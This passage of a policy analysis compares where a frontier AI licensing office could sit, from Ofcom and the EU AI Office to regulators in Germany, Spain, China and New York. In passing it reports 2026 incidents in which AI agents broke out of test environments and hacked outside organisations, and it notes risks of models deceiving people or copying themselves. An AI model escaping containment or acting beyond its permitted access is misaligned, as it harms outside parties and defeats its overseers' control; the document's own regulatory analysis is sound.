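The nuclear and offshore cases mostly concern a conflict between regulating an industry and promoting or profiting from it, so they are more relevant to the US Commerce Department than to Ofcom. Commerce helps American companies sell AI abroad, and under the FRONTIER Act its Secretary would also decide whether to halt a dangerous model. The Atomic Energy Commission's history is a reasonable argument against that arrangement, and against putting a British licensing office in the science department, which seeks investment from AI developers. It would be a poor argument against putting the office in Ofcom, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, although Ofcom's duty to consider growth creates a milder version of the same conflict.

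Both American cases also suggest that staff take years to change how they work after a reorganization, if they change at all. Four years is a short time for a nuclear plant, which may operate for 60, but developers can release several generations of frontier models in that time. If an AI regulator inherited people who had spent years helping developers improve their models, it would need new procedures and some new managers from its first day. The Kemeny findings do not mean it should refuse such people, because few others would know how to test the models.

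The FSA is the most relevant warning for Ofcom, because Ofcom's board would face a similar choice between online safety, which is in the news every week, and frontier models, which may cause no public harm for years. Parliament could easily monitor that choice by requiring Ofcom to publish how many of the board's substantial items concerned frontier AI. If the figure were one in 61, a select committee could ask why before a disaster happened.

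The creation of Ofcom supports merging regulators when their industries have converged. Frontier AI has only partly converged with the industries Ofcom regulates. Search engines and social networks now contain AI models, so frontier AI overlaps with them once Larkspur releases its assistant, but hardly at all while Larkspur is training the model.

McCracken decided the matter by looking at which bodies a regulator deals with most. That test would probably put a frontier office closer to the AI Security Institute than to Ofcom, because the office would need the institute's testers for every application and Ofcom only for some. This may be a reason to put the office and the institute in the same building, which McCracken thought helped health regulators cooperate. It does not require a merger with the institute, whose independence as an evaluator is useful.

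The HFEA is an imperfect precedent because, when ministers proposed to absorb it, it already had expert staff and public trust to lose and sensitive records to transfer. A country with no frontier licensing body would not risk any of these by placing a new unit in a host regulator. The HFEA also survived partly because clinics, scientists and peers defended it, and a new AI office would have few such defenders. McCracken's small savings are more relevant to a new AI office. At 7 per cent, they are even lower than the 11 per cent that a host would save in the invented British budget for a frontier office.

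Parliament made the Building Safety Regulator's approval compulsory before the regulator could handle the applications, and builders waited about three times as long as they should have. Larkspur applied four months before it planned to start training, so a 36-week wait would delay training by more than four months. Developers and ministers would then press for automatic approval or a weaker review. A legislature could avoid this by making the licence compulsory only after an independent reviewer had confirmed that the licensing office, whether standalone or part of a general regulator, had enough testers to meet its deadlines.

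## AI supervisors already placed inside or outside larger regulators

The EU, Germany, Spain, China and New York have each chosen a public body to supervise AI, but none of these bodies licenses training runs. China's internet regulator comes closest to licensing releases, because companies need its clearance before they offer a generative AI service to the public. From January 2027, large developers will have to file a form before they develop a frontier model in New York, but the form describes the company, not the model. Their records can therefore show how a host regulator treats AI supervision, but not how well it would decide on Larkspur's training run.

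| Body | Legal basis | Host | Staff | Main powers | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | European Commission's digital department | More than 140 planned in 2024 | Demand information; test models; have them withdrawn | Requests to more than 30 companies; no known fine |
| Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | AI Act; national bill of February 2026 | Itself, the network regulator | About 3,000 across all duties | Supervise AI systems, not models | Advice desk for businesses |
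| AESIA (Spain) | AI Act; Spanish decree of 2023 | None, but attached to the digital ministry | About 80 planned | Supervise AI systems, not models | Guides for companies; support for a test programme |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Interim measures of 2023 | Itself, the internet regulator | Not published | Clear generative AI services before public release | More than 700 services cleared by the end of 2025 |
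| DIGIT (New York) | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Register developers; receive reports; write rules | Registration portal open since November |

### The AI Office's powers over models

The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission's digital department, which also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, and the Office exercises them. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. The European Commission explains that developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model. They do not have to wait for approval, but they must address the model's risks, which according to Help Net Security's *EU begins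 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control.

Until 2 August 2026, the Office could deal with developers only informally. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers it has had since then. If Larkspur released its model in the EU, the Office could demand technical documents and a summary of the training data. If these were not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists raised an alert, it could test the model and ask for its source code. If it found a serious danger, it could require Larkspur to reduce it, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3 per cent would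 be more than €9 billion.

The Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with a developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding. Christoph compares this to how the Commission settles competition cases. Being part of the Commission helps the Office here, because it can draw on colleagues who have negotiated such promises with large companies for years.

### The first requests for information

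The Office began using these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests.

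Some of the requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not published a list of the recipients. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with copyright law.

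The Office's requests appear to be binding in practice, although the documents are titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, according to Mondaq, but these requests concerned models, for which the Act has a separate rule. Christoph notes that a developer can be fined for not responding.

Commenting on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

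The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, while an agent in a developer's internal test may run on an unreleased model. Requiring a licence for internal use would cover such models.

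As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model, though four months is too short to call this a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier AI case that took as long would outlast several generations of models, so the Office's influence will depend heavily on whether developers change their conduct before a case ends.

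### New tasks under the Omnibus

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, extended the Office's supervision to AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model, and to those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

In the EU, the AI Office would supervise both Larkspur's model and its assistant, and colleagues in the same department would supervise the social network if it were large enough. That would make it easier to connect the leaked passwords with the router attack, although data protection authorities would still handle the leak.

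The drawback is that the Office now has more routine work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool for the systems the Office supervises, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Complaints are easy to count, so under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model they would draw effort away from rare dangers. Christoph already considered the Office under-resourced in May. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To show whether safety work was suffering, the Commission would have to publish how many people worked on systemic risk and how many on copyright, complaints and ordinary AI systems.

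### Should the AI Office leave the Commission?

In its June 2023 negotiating text, the European Parliament called for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, though mostly to coordinate national authorities. The final Act left the Office in the Commission.

The main argument for moving the AI Office out of the European Commission is that commissioners who decide on a fine for an American developer also have to think about the EU's trade relations with the United States. In December 2025, soon after the Commission fined X, the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The leaders of a separate agency would face similar pressure, but they would not be responsible for trade policy.

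The European Commission promotes AI as well as regulating it, a milder version of the conflict at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even the role of the AI Office's lead scientific adviser covers innovation and adoption as well as testing models. A separate agency could concentrate on safety, but only if its statute left promotion to another body.

There are good arguments for leaving the Office inside the Commission. EU limits on delegation would make it hard for a separate agency to decide how much risk justifies a recall. An agency would also have less leverage over large companies than the Commission has. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and etailment reports that in September Google changed how it displayed search results. A developer might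 take a new agency's first warning less seriously.

On balance, it seems more practical to protect the Office inside the Commission than to move it. The safeguard suited to a separate evaluator would also work here. The Office would publish its findings first, and the commissioners would have to explain any departure from them.

### Germany's network regulator and Spain's new agency

The AI Act lets each member state choose who supervises the AI systems that fall outside the AI Office's remit. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. Spain created a separate agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA).

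Spain approved AESIA's statute in August 2023, and the agency began work in June 2024. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur opened an AI advice desk for businesses in July 2025, but Germany missed the EU's deadline that August for naming its authorities, and the federal cabinet did not approve the necessary bill until February 2026. Spain had decided to create AESIA before the EU finished negotiating the AI Act, whereas an early election and a change of government delayed the German bill, so Spain's earlier start does not show that a new agency is quicker to set up than a unit in an existing one.

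The two bodies' staffing is also hard to compare. Spain planned for about 80 people at AESIA, all working on AI. The Bundesnetzagentur has about 3,000 staff, but most work on energy, telecoms and other duties. When it became Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act in May 2024, it started that role with far fewer people than the government had estimated it would need, which shows that a large regulator does not necessarily move staff to a new duty.

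AESIA is a separate agency, but it is not very independent. It is attached to Spain's digital ministry, and the secretary of state responsible for AI presides over it. The Bundesnetzagentur falls under Germany's economics ministry and has also had problems with independence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had reserved for the federal government decisions that EU energy law gives to the regulator.

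Under the German bill, an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the most sensitive uses of AI, such as in policing and border control, which is a limited form of ring-fencing. Germany's data protection authorities had wanted to supervise these uses themselves, partly because they already oversee how the police handle personal data.

Neither AESIA nor the Bundesnetzagentur seems to have published a fine under the AI Act, so there are no first cases to compare. Spain's government admitted 12 high-risk AI systems to a supervised test programme in 2025, and AESIA has drawn on the programme to publish guides for companies. The Bundesnetzagentur's published work has also been mostly advice. Both have little to enforce yet because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

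Once those rules apply, researchers could compare how long each body takes to handle a complaint, how often courts overturn its decisions, and how many of its AI specialists leave. The results would be only indirect evidence about frontier licensing, because neither body would decide on Larkspur's model. The AI Office is responsible for that, and since the Omnibus neither body would supervise Larkspur's assistant either.

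### How a generative AI service gets cleared in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is a general digital regulator responsible for online content, personal data and cybersecurity. It is also an office of the Communist Party. The CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023, which took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. Larkspur could therefore train its model in China, and use it to build a successor, without needing the CAC's clearance under these measures.

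The filing requirement applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots. A company first assesses its training data and its model's answers, or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its blocked keywords, test questions and user agreement. Provincial officials test the model themselves and forward the file to the central office, which makes the final decision. A company that only builds on a model that has already completed this process can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

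This procedure works like a release licence, because a company that needs the filing cannot legally launch until the CAC accepts it. Its Chinese name, *bei'an*, sounds more like registration, since it means putting something on record.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, an average of more than one a day during 2025. It does not publish how many services it rejected or sent back, so nobody can calculate an approval rate. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were putting batches of questions to models, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee at one company said officials had failed its model without giving a clear reason and that passing took months.

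Most of these services are not frontier models, and the CAC has to handle them largely by routine, as Ofcom does with radio licences. The numbers show that a general regulator can process many releases, but not that it can assess a dangerous one.

### What the Chinese tests cover

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements for these assessments in February 2024. The requirements list 31 risks and recommend a minimum number of test questions for each. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

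| Type of risk | Risks listed | Minimum questions for each | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of "core socialist values", such as subversion or separatism | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial misconduct | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violation of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |
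| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

Socialist values and discrimination account for 850 of these 1,130 questions, or about 75 per cent. A company needs at least 2,000 questions altogether but can choose how to distribute the other 870. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions, which covers only socialist values and discrimination.

The 2024 document also directed companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. It set no minimum number of test questions and no pass mark for these dangers. A model could therefore meet every numerical requirement without anyone testing it for the abilities that a frontier licence is meant to control.

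This fits the idea that a content regulator will mostly examine content, but it does not prove that the choice of regulator caused it. The Communist Party would probably want political control over chatbots whichever agency tested them. The rules were also written when chatbots were new and governments everywhere were worried about what they might produce.

The EU's AI Office also belongs to a department that enforces rules on online content, but its first safety requests were about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The most likely reason is that the AI Act requires developers to address systemic risks, whereas the Chinese filing duty depends on a service's influence over public opinion. The issues the law covers seem to matter more than which regulator enforces it.

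The CAC has also addressed catastrophic risks, though outside the filing system. In September 2025 the standards committee, with the CAC's guidance, published a voluntary framework that discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons. If Parliament gave frontier licensing to Ofcom, it could reduce the risk of a similar imbalance by listing in the statute the dangerous abilities that Ofcom must test for.

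### A frontier AI office in New York's financial regulator

New York placed its frontier AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT will administer the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints with the state senate's consent.

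Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can ask for more information and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), make rules. Although the filing requirement resembles a training licence, the Act sets no safety test that a developer must pass before it starts training.

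The office will learn more about internal use than most regulators do. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must confidentially send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical incident starts when the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the company must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

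DIGIT shares enforcement with the state attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

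This division gives some protection against a governor who wants to be lenient. But the attorney general may not see everything DIGIT sees, because the Act requires DIGIT only to consider sending her incident reports and risk summaries. Her office does not depend entirely on DIGIT for information, though, because it has a portal for whistleblowers.

A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. New York has therefore put administration, litigation and evaluation in separate institutions, none of which can refuse permission for a training run.

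### Why a financial regulator?

State officials have explained why they wanted the law more clearly than why they chose DFS. Governor Kathy Hochul said the law was needed "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril" and accused President Trump of abdicating responsibility, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The Act's findings give reasons for standard disclosures and prompt incident reports, but both would be possible if another agency housed the office.

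Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. A National Law Review article predicts that DFS will make detailed document requests and reach settlements that require companies to change how they operate. DFS has also licensed cryptocurrency companies since 2015, so it has some practice in regulating a new technology.

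Another benefit is access to systems that financial regulators already use. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. A standalone office would have to build such a system or negotiate access to one.

These strengths, like Ofcom's, do not include testing frontier models. DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. His background suits an office that will begin by checking filings and safety frameworks. If New York later required a licence to train frontier models, DIGIT would need its own technical specialists or a formal right to use Binghamton's.

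### California and New York as a test of hosts

In AEI's October report comparing the state laws, John Bailey supports this modest start, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for those laws. Starting with transparency also makes the choice of host less important, because an office that collects and checks disclosures needs fewer rare skills than one that decides whether a model is safe.

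The state laws could still provide unusually good evidence about host agencies, because from January 2027 two very different ones will receive much the same information from the same companies. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, while New York sends them to a financial regulator. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

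Researchers could compare how often each office asks a developer for more evidence, how many faults it finds in the frameworks, and how quickly it acts on an incident. The comparison would be imperfect because California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York charges developers for its office's costs. But the companies and models would be the same, which was not true in any of the earlier mergers and separations of regulators. To make the comparison possible, both states would need to record their follow-up questions and response times from the first filing.
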